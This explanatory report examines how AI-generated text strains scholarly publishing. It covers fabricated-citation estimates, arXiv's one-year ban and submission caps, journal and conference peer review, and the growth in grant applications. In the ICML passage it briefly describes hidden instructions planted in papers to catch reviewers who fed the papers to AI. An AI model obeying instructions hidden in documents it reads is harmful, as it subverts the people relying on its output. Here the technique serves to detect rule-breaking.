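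ACL's statement does not mention any such chance to respond. Asking authors for a copy of the cited work would quickly resolve most doubtful cases, including a citation to an unpublished manuscript. NeurIPS took a similar step in 2026 with its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. After running an AI-text detector on the submissions, it rejected 178. For another 123, it gave authors a chance to show that people had done a substantial part of the work.

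## arXiv moderation and the one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as fabricated references. arXiv, which opened in 1991, is a free online repository of preprints, which are papers released without waiting for peer review. It covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and AI researchers often post their papers there first. Other researchers cite arXiv papers straight away, and some of these papers never appear anywhere else.

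### A minute per paper

arXiv does screen papers before posting them, but only lightly. Its web page *Volunteer Moderators* describes hundreds of subject experts who check that a paper is in the right category and likely to interest researchers. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. A moderator might screen ten papers on a typical day, in about ten minutes. The average arXiv paper has about 30 references, so a moderator who spent the whole minute on them would have two seconds for each.

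*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Screening that many papers for one minute each would take about 670 hours a month. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

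### Estimating fabricated citations

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many fabricated citations get through this kind of screening. One of them, Paul Ginsparg, founded arXiv. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, most from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science, law and humanities preprints) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

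Their software searched for each reference's title in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, and matched 95.1% of references. Many of the rest were not academic works, or the software had misread their titles. The researchers used an AI model to remove the non-academic entries, which left 2.33% unmatched. They then used it to extract the titles again, which left 1.54%. They looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title.

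As in the conference audits, some of the references that still had no match were ordinary errors or works missing from the databases. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers treated that level as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as fabricated. In simplified form,

*fabricated citations ≈ references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023)*

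Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month's papers contain a million references and 0.9% of them are unmatched, up from 0.5% before 2023. At the earlier rate, about 5,000 of the 9,000 unmatched references would be ordinary errors, and the other 4,000 would be fabrications. The calculation doesn't identify which ones are fabricated, so anyone who accused an author over one of the 9,000 would be wrong more often than right. Epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a similar way, without determining the cause of each death.

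By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated citations in the four collections in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 estimated for August, so nearly two-thirds of that month's fabrications were in journal articles. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) mistakenly places all 146,932 in preprints.

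The estimate depends on the normal error rate staying the same. Slow indexing of the newest papers, for example, would raise the unmatched share even if nobody had invented a reference. However, papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which slow indexing alone would not explain. The method can also miss fabrications because it tests only titles. A real title with invented authors passes, and so may an invented title that several papers have repeated.

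### A few in each paper

Most of the affected papers seem to contain only a few fabrications. Over the study period, the share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In a list of 30 references, a tenth is three, which a moderator skimming the paper is unlikely to notice.

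Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. Both findings could be right, because Zhao and colleagues measured how fabrications were spread across papers, not authors, and a prolific author could put one or two fabrications in each of many papers.

They did find that these authors tended to be newcomers. On arXiv, the last-named authors on affected papers had 62% fewer publications up to 2022 than those on comparable papers, but by 2025 they had largely caught up in annual output. Inexperienced authors are less likely to spot a false reference, and they are now writing much more.

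### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators were therefore stopping some fabrications, probably because careless references often come with other faults that moderators can spot quickly. But the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated citations submitted to arXiv got past moderation.

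Journals failed to catch most of the fabricated references that preprint servers had missed. In a comparison of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, 85.3% of the fabrications remained after peer review and editing.

The two rates come from different servers, so multiplying them to conclude that 67% of fabrications get past both checks would be unreliable. The first rate is for arXiv, and the second is for biology papers on a server with its own screening. The second also covers only preprints that a journal eventually published. It leaves out any others that editors rejected because of their references, so journals may filter out more fabrications than it suggests.

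A journal's standing is a weak indicator of how well it checks references. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had markedly fewer fabricated references and the least influential tenth had markedly more, but there was no clear trend among the rest.

### A stricter count in medicine

Topaz and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, identified individual fabricated references instead of estimating a total. They examined about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and checked the 97.1 million references that had a permanent identifier (a DOI or PubMed number). They counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from the main databases, and they also checked cases by hand. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares these methods with those of Zhao and colleagues.

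Researchers found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing at least one rose tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Both studies show a steep rise, but their totals differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in 38 months in their *Lancet* study. Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* study did not check references without an identifier, and invented papers often have none. Its figure is therefore closer to a minimum, while the larger estimate could be too high if ordinary errors have also increased. Badalova and Mayr add that the *Lancet* study does not prove that AI invented every false reference, since some could come from deliberate manipulation or from paper mills, companies that sell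 authorship of papers.

### The ban

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in a series of posts on X. arXiv already penalised authors who broke its code of conduct, but Dietterich told Nature that it had only recently standardised the penalties for misusing AI. It was publicising them as a deterrent.

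Authors may still use AI, but the ban applies when a paper contains what Dietterich (2026) called "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". Examples included a fabricated reference, a chatbot's offer to revise its summary, and a note to replace a table's made-up data with real numbers. Dietterich reasoned that authors who miss such things have probably not checked the rest of the paper either.

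arXiv uses software to decide which papers need a closer look. The Next Web suggested that arXiv could enforce the rule without an AI-detection system, but Dietterich wrote that it applies "a standard LLM detection algorithm" to find papers that need scrutiny. An AI-text detector does not look up references, so it could easily miss a paper that people wrote themselves apart from a few citations. Readers can also file complaints about papers that arXiv has already posted.

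In an email quoted by Slashdot, Dietterich said that a moderator documents the problem and the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban. One offence is enough, but authors can appeal. Under arXiv's *Appealing a moderation decision*, appellate moderators review appeals of ordinary moderation decisions, usually within two weeks, with no detailed feedback and no further appeal. An author facing a one-year ban would have good reason to want a fuller explanation.

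After the one-year ban, according to Dietterich's posts, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. In that version, authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv will require peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases", depending on the offence. It typically lifts the restriction after three peer-reviewed papers.

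This requirement shifts the checking to journals and conferences. If each of the three papers needs three reviews, an author's return to arXiv takes at least nine reviews. Many of these papers would have gone to a journal anyway, so the number of extra reviews may be small. But arXiv would rely on peer review to screen authors it no longer trusts, and in the bioRxiv sample most fabrications remained after peer review. Some journals are also struggling with a surge in submissions.

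### Can arXiv enforce it?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that judging each case and answering appeals would be "quite onerous", even if arXiv pursued only a small fraction of offenders. Richardson argued that authors would have little reason to start checking if arXiv enforced the rule selectively to save time.

A rough calculation supports the first point. Zhao and colleagues measured a rise in affected arXiv papers equal to at least 3.7% of all papers. At that rate, about 1,500 of the papers submitted in September 2026 would contain fabricated references. If documenting and confirming each case and hearing any appeal took half an hour on average, this would take 750 hours a month, more than the 670 hours needed to screen every submission for one minute.

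As with lawyers' fines, whether selective enforcement would deter anyone depends on the size of the penalty. Checking 30 references at three minutes each takes an hour and a half. If skipping the check carries a 1% risk of a ban, checking saves time only if the author would lose more than 150 hours of work to a ban. A young machine-learning researcher could easily lose more than that in a year without arXiv, but someone who buys a single paper from a paper mill to get a promotion may lose almost nothing.

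Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies paper mills, welcomed the ban because she sees it as aimed mainly at the mills rather than at legitimate authors. Evidence that fabrications are thinly spread suggests that it will also affect many researchers whose papers are otherwise genuine. These researchers have more to lose from a ban, so it is most likely to deter them.

Another objection is that arXiv might go easier on well-known researchers. When a user on X raised this, Dietterich agreed that both the software and the moderators could be biased and invited researchers to study the process. Even fair enforcement would fall mostly on newcomers, because they are more likely to cite papers that do not exist and have fewer colleagues to warn them.

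Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI tools for peer review, told Nature that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to accept their work, and that platforms need to work together. Unless they do, a ban reduces the workload of arXiv's moderators but shifts some of the checking to other preprint servers.

arXiv does not seem to have published the number of authors it has banned, so it is hard to tell which of these predictions is right. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held back for closer review had risen faster, putting "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. These figures measure the moderators' workload, and would rise with or without a ban. A better test would be to repeat Zhao and colleagues' analysis on papers from before and after May 2026.

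### Co-authors

arXiv's code of conduct makes every author fully responsible for everything in a paper, including text that AI produced. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich what would happen if a stranger put Kontorovich's name on an AI-generated paper without permission. Others asked about physics papers with huge author lists, and one suggested that arXiv should ask co-authors to confirm their involvement.

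Sigurðsson answered most of this in July. arXiv normally holds co-authors jointly responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed. It treats adding someone without their knowledge as serious misconduct and would generally refer the person who did it to their institution. If a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration find and punish whoever posted it, though it might also suspend that person. There have already been several such cases, in which members posted papers without internal approval or outsiders named a collaboration that knew nothing about the paper.

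These answers protect people who never agreed to be authors. But like EMNLP's rule, the ban can still apply to a co-author who left the references to a colleague. That co-author can avoid the risk by checking the references or asking who did. Several co-authors may therefore check the same references, which takes more time but makes it more likely that someone opens the sources.

The ban also becomes less useful as research tools improve. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested academic search tools that retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation, and he reports that they almost never invent references. They still get small details wrong and cite real papers for claims those papers do not support. Neither kind of error is incontrovertible evidence, and a moderator with a minute per paper will not find them.

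### Limits on volume

arXiv has separately tried to reduce the number of papers its moderators have to read. On 31 October 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless the author could prove that a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them, as Singh (2025) reports. Review articles summarise other people's research, so a chatbot can produce one without any new results. The Decoder reports that arXiv had complained of a "flood" of these two types of paper, many of them AI-generated. Like the ban, this rule makes journals and conferences do the first serious check.

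Under the newest limit, which took effect on 1 October 2026, each author in any field may submit only two new papers a month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. According to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in Nature, Sigurðsson thinks the surge comes mainly from AI tools.

Even with an author cap of two papers a month, arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. But the cap does not affect the many people who submit only one or two papers a month, and if AI helps more of them finish a paper, the total will keep growing.

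The biologist and open-science advocate Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to moderators' available time, even though researchers using AI can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. If a moderator wrongly rejects a paper, the researcher loses half of that month's allowance and may file an appeal that another volunteer has to read.

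## Submissions and reviews at the journal Organization Science

An arXiv moderator can screen a paper in a minute, but a journal may ask several experts to spend hours on it. *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, is one of the few to have studied how AI-written papers affect that work. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), written by four of the journal's editors, analysed 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The study did not look for fabricated references, so it is mostly about the burden of handling many papers.

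### Measuring AI writing

The editors ran the abstract of each submission through Pangram, the AI-text detector that Shah and Levy used on court complaints. Pangram gave them research credits. A score below 15% means little or no AI writing, and the editors treated anything above 70% as mainly AI-generated. They also tested 230 full manuscripts. Papers with high-scoring abstracts usually had high scores throughout, although individual papers varied a lot.

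The online appendix to *More Versus Better* uses 2,022 submissions from before ChatGPT to test Pangram for the bias against non-native English speakers that Georgetown Law warned about. Teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries scored no higher than other teams, so this bias probably did not distort the results. But Pangram analyzes only the wording, so it cannot detect whether authors used AI for their analysis or show whether the ideas in an AI-written paper are their own.

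### The 42% rise

Gartenberg and colleagues report that submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared submissions from January 2024 through November 2025 with those from January 2022 through November 2023. They label the earlier period "before ChatGPT", although about half of it came after the release, so the rise since the release may be larger. The pandemic had produced a 20% increase.

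Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so those with more AI writing account for the whole increase in the total. The editors conclude that AI drove nearly all the growth. But some authors who now write with AI would have submitted the same paper anyway, and the counts do not distinguish those papers from ones submitted only because of AI.

To test whether career incentives contributed, the editors used a list of 24 journals by which the University of Texas at Dallas has ranked business schools since 2005. They compared 48 schools whose output in those journals had grown strongly after 2005 with 48 similar schools whose output had not. After ChatGPT appeared, each school in the first group sent *Organization Science* roughly one extra paper every ten months. About 60% of the extra papers scored between 15% and 30%, a range in which papers do as well as human-written ones. This supports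 the idea that incentives increase the number of submissions, but it is weak evidence that they lead to bad ones.

Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, puts much of the responsibility on universities that judge researchers by how many papers they publish. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), he compares blaming junior researchers to "shooting the horses after we steered them off a cliff".

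### From submission to decision

A managing editor first checks each manuscript for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor then rejects it or passes it to a senior editor who knows the subject better. The senior editor can also reject it without review, or send it to reviewers, who write comments and recommend a decision. The editor then rejects the paper or invites the authors to revise it.

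The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues write that desk rejection is nearly 30 percentage points more common above a score of 30% than below it. Their own counts put the rates at 62% and 43%, a gap of 19 points. The gap comes close to 30 points only for papers scoring above 70%.

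The AI-written abstracts were also harder to read. The editors' main measure was a standard formula in which a higher score means easier prose:

*Reading Ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word*

Adding one syllable to every tenth word lowers the score by about 8.5 points, as much as making every sentence eight words longer. The formula does not measure whether the argument makes sense. Thiel (2026) objects, in *In defense of more and better AI*, that the formula rewards an Anglo-American taste for short sentences and common words. AI-written abstracts did better on some other measures, with less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail. The study therefore shows that AI prose is denser, but it does not show that the research behind it is worse.

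### Why heavy AI users get rejected

Editors may reject these papers because AI made them worse, because authors with weak papers rely more on AI, or because the editors dislike the prose. Comparing papers by the same author helps to separate these explanations. Among first authors with at least two submissions, papers with fully AI-written abstracts were 25 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than papers with fully human-written ones. When the editors compared only papers by the same first author, the gap shrank to 5.5 points, which could be due to chance.

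Most of the gap in rejection rates seems to come from differences between authors who use AI heavily and those who don't. Thiel concludes that all of it does, but the margin of error is too wide to establish that, running from about 6 points below zero to 17 above. The link between AI and denser prose largely remained in the same comparison, so AI probably does change how people write.

Authors who used AI to overcome a language barrier seem to have gained little. Teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries were 32 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than other teams with similar AI scores, and using more AI did not narrow the gap.

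A weak paper takes up editors' time whether or not AI made it weak, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If careless authors are the problem, banning AI would not make their papers good, though it might reduce how many they can write.

### The hours behind a weak paper

Estimates of review time vary and rely on reviewers' recollections. *A billion-dollar donation*, a study of the cost of peer review, uses an average of six hours per review. *Scientific sinkhole*, based on a survey of 308 people, gives a median of four hours for a first review, worth $179 in wages. In a poll by SciPinion, the most common answer was two to four hours.

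*Organization Science* received about 3.5 reviews for each paper it sent out, including reviews of revised versions. Assume three in the first round, half an hour of editors' time to screen a submission, and two more hours to handle a paper that goes to review. At six hours per review,

*expected hours = 0.5 + chance of review × (3 × 6 + 2)*

Editors send 30.4% of papers with AI-writing scores above 70% to review, so each additional one takes about 6.6 hours on average, or 4.8 hours if a review takes four hours. A paper with little AI writing takes nearly 12 hours because it is more likely to reach reviewers. Desk rejection therefore limits the time spent on heavily AI-written papers, but a weak paper that editors do send to review takes more than 20 hours.

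Finding reviewers takes time too. Silverchair, which owns the submission system ScholarOne, reports that editors now need an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, nearly double the number in 2018. At that rate, three reviews would take 13 or 14 invitations.

*Organization Science* has coped by recruiting more volunteers. It increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. The number of papers per deputy editor has stayed about the same, although the total work has grown. Some deputies still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. At half an hour each, that takes more than 125 hours, not counting time spent helping to improve good papers.

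Rejected papers can go to another journal and take up its editors' time. Gartenberg and colleagues found that 1.9% of the rejected papers with scores above 70% had since appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with scores below 15%. The 1.9% was only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal.

### Is this journal typical?

ScholarOne handles submissions for many journals, including *Organization Science*. Dahl, who manages it at Silverchair, published figures for the whole platform in May 2026 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before, for a total rise of about 56% in two years. Submissions to *Organization Science* grew by 42% between two periods that also began two years apart, which does not look unusual by comparison,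 although the journal's figures stop before the 2026 surge.

Submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals, rising 81% at those that had received fewer than 15 in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl cautions that this could reflect careless AI-assisted papers aimed at journals with little screening, or legitimate growth as researchers find new places to publish. There may also be a statistical reason, since some journals fall into the smallest group because they had an unusually quiet quarter, and their numbers would recover anyway. The increases are small in absolute terms, as a journal going from ten submissions to eighteen grows by 80%.

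Eight extra papers can still be a lot for a part-time editor with no administrative help. A small journal may also struggle to find two more senior editors, while a prestigious one can recruit 30.

Editors across the platform are also rejecting more papers without review. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections grew by 72%, while total decisions grew by 43%. Desk rejections per accepted paper rose from 1.69 to 2.49, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%. Much of the added editorial work therefore went into papers that journals did not publish.

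### Reviews written with AI

More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI writing. Gartenberg and fellow editors compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's usual habits. AI-written reviews were much harder to read, covered a narrower range of topics, and focused more on theory and less on data. The editors measured topics by counting words such as "framework" and "mechanism", so part of the shift towards theory may be a change in vocabulary.

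They found no clear sign that AI-written reviews changed decisions, and suspect that editors ignored these reviews or relied on the human ones. If so, an editor who receives one AI-written review among three has to judge more of the paper themselves. Thiel sees this result as a mild argument for a transparent AI review system run by the journal, since even uncontrolled use seems to have done little harm. But if editors ignored the AI-written reviews, that could explain the lack of harm, and the editors would still have been short a reviewer.

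Reviewers at AI conferences seem to have used AI more. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector and urges conferences to use such tools. When Pangram tested the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classified none as fully AI-generated. That makes a large overcount unlikely, although the company ran the test itself.

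ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use and take responsibility for the output. They were also short of time. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers produced 76,139 reviews in two weeks. At six hours per review, that is about 25 hours each. Some of the time reviewers saved by using AI became extra work for authors. Emi mentions an author who complained of receiving 40 AI-generated questions from one reviewer.

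ICML tested two policies on AI reviewing in 2026. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some reviewers to a complete ban on AI and others to a policy that let them use it to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper. For papers with reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores were almost identical.

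Many reviewers broke the rules, so this does not show that AI-written reviews are as good as human ones. Pangram rated only 48% of the sampled reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the looser policy. Because AI use differed by just 13 percentage points, the experiment could easily miss a half-point effect on each review's score on ICML's six-point scale. Emi found that AI-written ICLR reviews gave higher scores, and the ICML results do not rule out the same effect there.

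The ban was also hard to enforce. ICML hid instructions in papers that exposed 398 reviewers who were also authors, and it rejected 497 of their submissions. This test flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using AI, even though the survey excluded the reviewers ICML had caught.

### When the check is delegated

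A journal asks several people to review a paper because each may notice something the others miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each human reviewer misses 60% of serious flaws and a chatbot misses only 40%. If three people review a paper independently, the share that gets past all of them is

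*0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%*

If all three reviewers pasted the paper into the same chatbot and got the same answer, they would miss 40% of errors, even though the chatbot catches more than any one of them would alone. Two people and one chatbot would miss about 14%. Real reviews are neither fully independent nor identical, so the difference would be smaller.

An author may also have asked the same chatbot for criticism before submitting and fixed whatever it found, so asking it again would add little. Someone has to judge whether an AI-written review is right, which can take as long as reviewing the paper. And a reviewer who relies on AI may not notice a fabricated reference. Most fabricated references in preprints already survive peer review.

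AI could work alongside people to catch errors they tend to miss. At AAAI-26, another AI conference, authors and committee members rated AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. Thiel suggests training an AI "co-editor" on a journal's past papers to advise authors and help reviewers with the literature. Tired reviewers could then concentrate on the methods and on problems that AI misses.

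### Caps and fees

The Organization Science AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III* discusses submission fees, annual caps and AI-text detectors that help editors decide which papers need a closer look. It presents these as options rather than recommendations. The editors oppose automatic rejection based on an AI score.

Lawford (2026) reports in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that other journals have already acted to limit submissions. *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight new submissions in 24 months. From January 2027, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will allow three a year, no more than two of which may be desk-rejected. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* adopted an annual quota after its submissions tripled in a year, and ICLR has announced limits for 2027. *California Management Review*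 found its caps insufficient and introduced a fee in September 2026.

Lawford argues that a cap can improve submissions as well as reduce them, because authors have to choose their best work. Suppose an author has *M* papers, each with a quality drawn at random between 0 and 1, and may submit *K* of them. The average quality of the submitted papers is then expected to be

*1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))*

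With a limit of two submissions, an author who has written four papers submits two that average 0.70 in quality. If AI helps that author write nine, the average rises to 0.85 and the journal still receives only two papers from them. The limit raises quality only if authors can rank their own papers. Authors greatly overestimate their chances of acceptance, but at ICML their rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

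A cap would probably have less effect at *Organization Science*, where 71% of submissions over a longer period came from first-time submitters. A fee would apply to them too. At $179 per review, it would have to be about $280 per submission to cover the reviewers' time on an average paper in the first round. Some researchers could easily afford that, but others could not. In Lawford's model, a fee high enough to control a large surge in submissions can exclude all but the authors least sensitive to cost, regardless of the quality of the others' papers.

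## Grant applications and the panels that assess them

Grant panels, usually groups of scientists, decide which research proposals to fund. Unlike journal reviewers, they judge work that hasn't been done yet. Because they do little fact-checking, AI has so far mainly affected how many proposals they read.

### How a panel works

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in Europe, has 91 panels that each meet twice a year in Brussels. According to a letter from its president, Maria Leptin (ERC, 2026), a panel shortlists proposals at the first meeting, then interviews and ranks the applicants at the second. She wrote that this worked well when a panel had 50 to 150 proposals, but some now have more than 250. If a panel spent 40 hours of a week-long meeting on discussion, 100 proposals would get 24 minutes each and 250 would get less than ten.

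The most important claims in a proposal are predictions, which a panel cannot look up. The panel takes on trust much of the rest, such as the description of early results or a partner's promise to help. It could check the references, but its job is to compare proposals. In court, an opposing lawyer has a reason to expose a false statement. An applicant's rivals have a similar reason, but they usually don't see the proposal.

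Panels also judge whether a team can do what it promises. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare a plan to study AI news systems in a little-spoken language with one to study a popular English-language system. The second team already has data and early results, so a panel could reasonably call its project more feasible. If panels keep deciding this way, the smaller language will remain poorly studied.

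### Fabrications in proposals

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, warned applicants in a July 2025 notice that AI may fabricate citations. Neither NIH (2025) nor Leptin's letter gives an example of a panel finding one.

This is weak evidence that fabrications are rare. Funders keep proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot audit them as GPTZero audited the NeurIPS papers. A panel member who notices a false reference can give the proposal a low score, and since most proposals fail, nobody has to record the reason. Most false references probably go unnoticed, as they do in peer review.

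The ERC's latest competition for early-career researchers drew 7,710 proposals. If each had 50 references, and 0.39% of those were fabricated, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, the proposals would contain about 1,500 fabricated references. The ERC could test this estimate by running a reference checker on the proposals. The scan would cost about $300 at the $0.04 per document that Russinovich and colleagues reported, but people would still have to check what it flagged.

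The penalties are heavy enough to deter applicants who expect to be checked. NIH can suspend or end a grant if it detects AI-generated content after the award. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, can indefinitely bar a person from applying for AI-related misconduct, according to its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*.

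### The 57% rise

In April 2026, Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), published an analysis in *Nature* of applications to 12 funders. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

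By 2024 applications had risen only 17%, so most of the growth came in the following year:

*1.57 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 1.34*

A one-year jump of 34% could reflect better models and wider use, and is hard to explain by the launch of ChatGPT alone. NIH has more direct evidence of AI's effect, having found that it enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that Rees and Wilsdon think AI has played a significant part in the rise in grant applications, but wrote that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" its role. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points to tighter finances in Britain, where researchers have fewer opportunities in some areas and more pressure to win the remaining grants. Rejected applicants may also try again, so a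 low success rate can lead to more applications.

The ERC's figures show how uneven the growth has been.

| ERC scheme | Latest call | Proposals | Change from previous call | Change over two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting (early career) | 2027 | 7,710 | +60% | +96% |
| Consolidator (mid-career) | 2026 | 3,060 | −2% | +32% |
| Advanced (established researchers) | 2026 | 3,458 | +4% | +37% |
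| Synergy (small groups) | 2026 | 957 | +34% | +74% |

The Starting and Synergy figures come from ERC and The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026), the Advanced figures from ERC (2026), and the Consolidator figures from *EUR 673 million is allocated to finance ERC Consolidator Grants 2026*.

Consolidator and Advanced applications rose by about a third in 2025 and then barely changed. AI writing tools did not get worse in 2026, so they cannot be the only influence on these numbers. The latest Starting Grant surge has another obvious cause: the ERC doubled the eligibility window. According to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), a summary of a *Nature* report, the ERC used to accept people two to seven years after their PhD and now accepts anyone up to ten years after it. But this change does not explain the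 57% rise, because Rees and Wilsdon's data end before it.

The number of applicants based in the United States also rose, from 116 to 169 in the 2026 Starting Grant call, but the additional 53 account for only 6% of that call's growth.

### Reviewer hours per award

When a funder's budget is fixed, extra applications do not produce extra grants. They only increase the reviewing behind each one:

*reviewer hours per award = reviewer hours per application ÷ success rate*

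The ERC funded 421 of 4,807 Starting Grant proposals in the 2026 call, a success rate of 8.8%. For 2027 its budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, enough for 373 grants, as Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports. With 7,710 proposals, the success rate will be about 4.8%. Assuming each proposal takes eight hours of reviewers' time on average, the reviewing time per award rises from 91 hours to 165. If the ERC could still fund 421 grants, it would rise to 147 hours, so the extra applications account for about three-quarters of the increase.

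Applicants may be no worse off as a group. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to write a proposal from 200 hours to 100 between the 2026 and 2027 calls. Applicants would then spend about 2,070 hours for every grant awarded in 2027, compared with about 2,280 in 2026. The time saved would cover the extra proposals, while reviewers' work per award grew by 81%.

### When good writing stops being a signal

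Rees and Wilsdon also argue that AI makes proposals harder to tell apart. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees calls this "quality compression" and says that when every proposal is well written, "the quality floor rises, but the ceiling stays the same." AI improves the weaker proposals most, so panels lose writing quality as a clue to which proposals are stronger.

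An example with invented numbers shows how much that clue could be worth. Suppose a fifth of proposals contain an excellent idea. Before AI, 80% of those are well written, compared with 30% of the others. A well-written proposal then has a 40% chance of containing an excellent idea:

*(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%*

If AI makes every proposal well written, the chance that a well-written proposal has an excellent idea drops to 20%, the same as for a proposal picked at random. The panel can still find the excellent ideas, but only by studying the science of every proposal.

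Rees and Wilsdon report that only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold for further consideration in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. This fits their argument, but some of the fall may have happened before ChatGPT. The fall could also reflect better ideas or only better writing.

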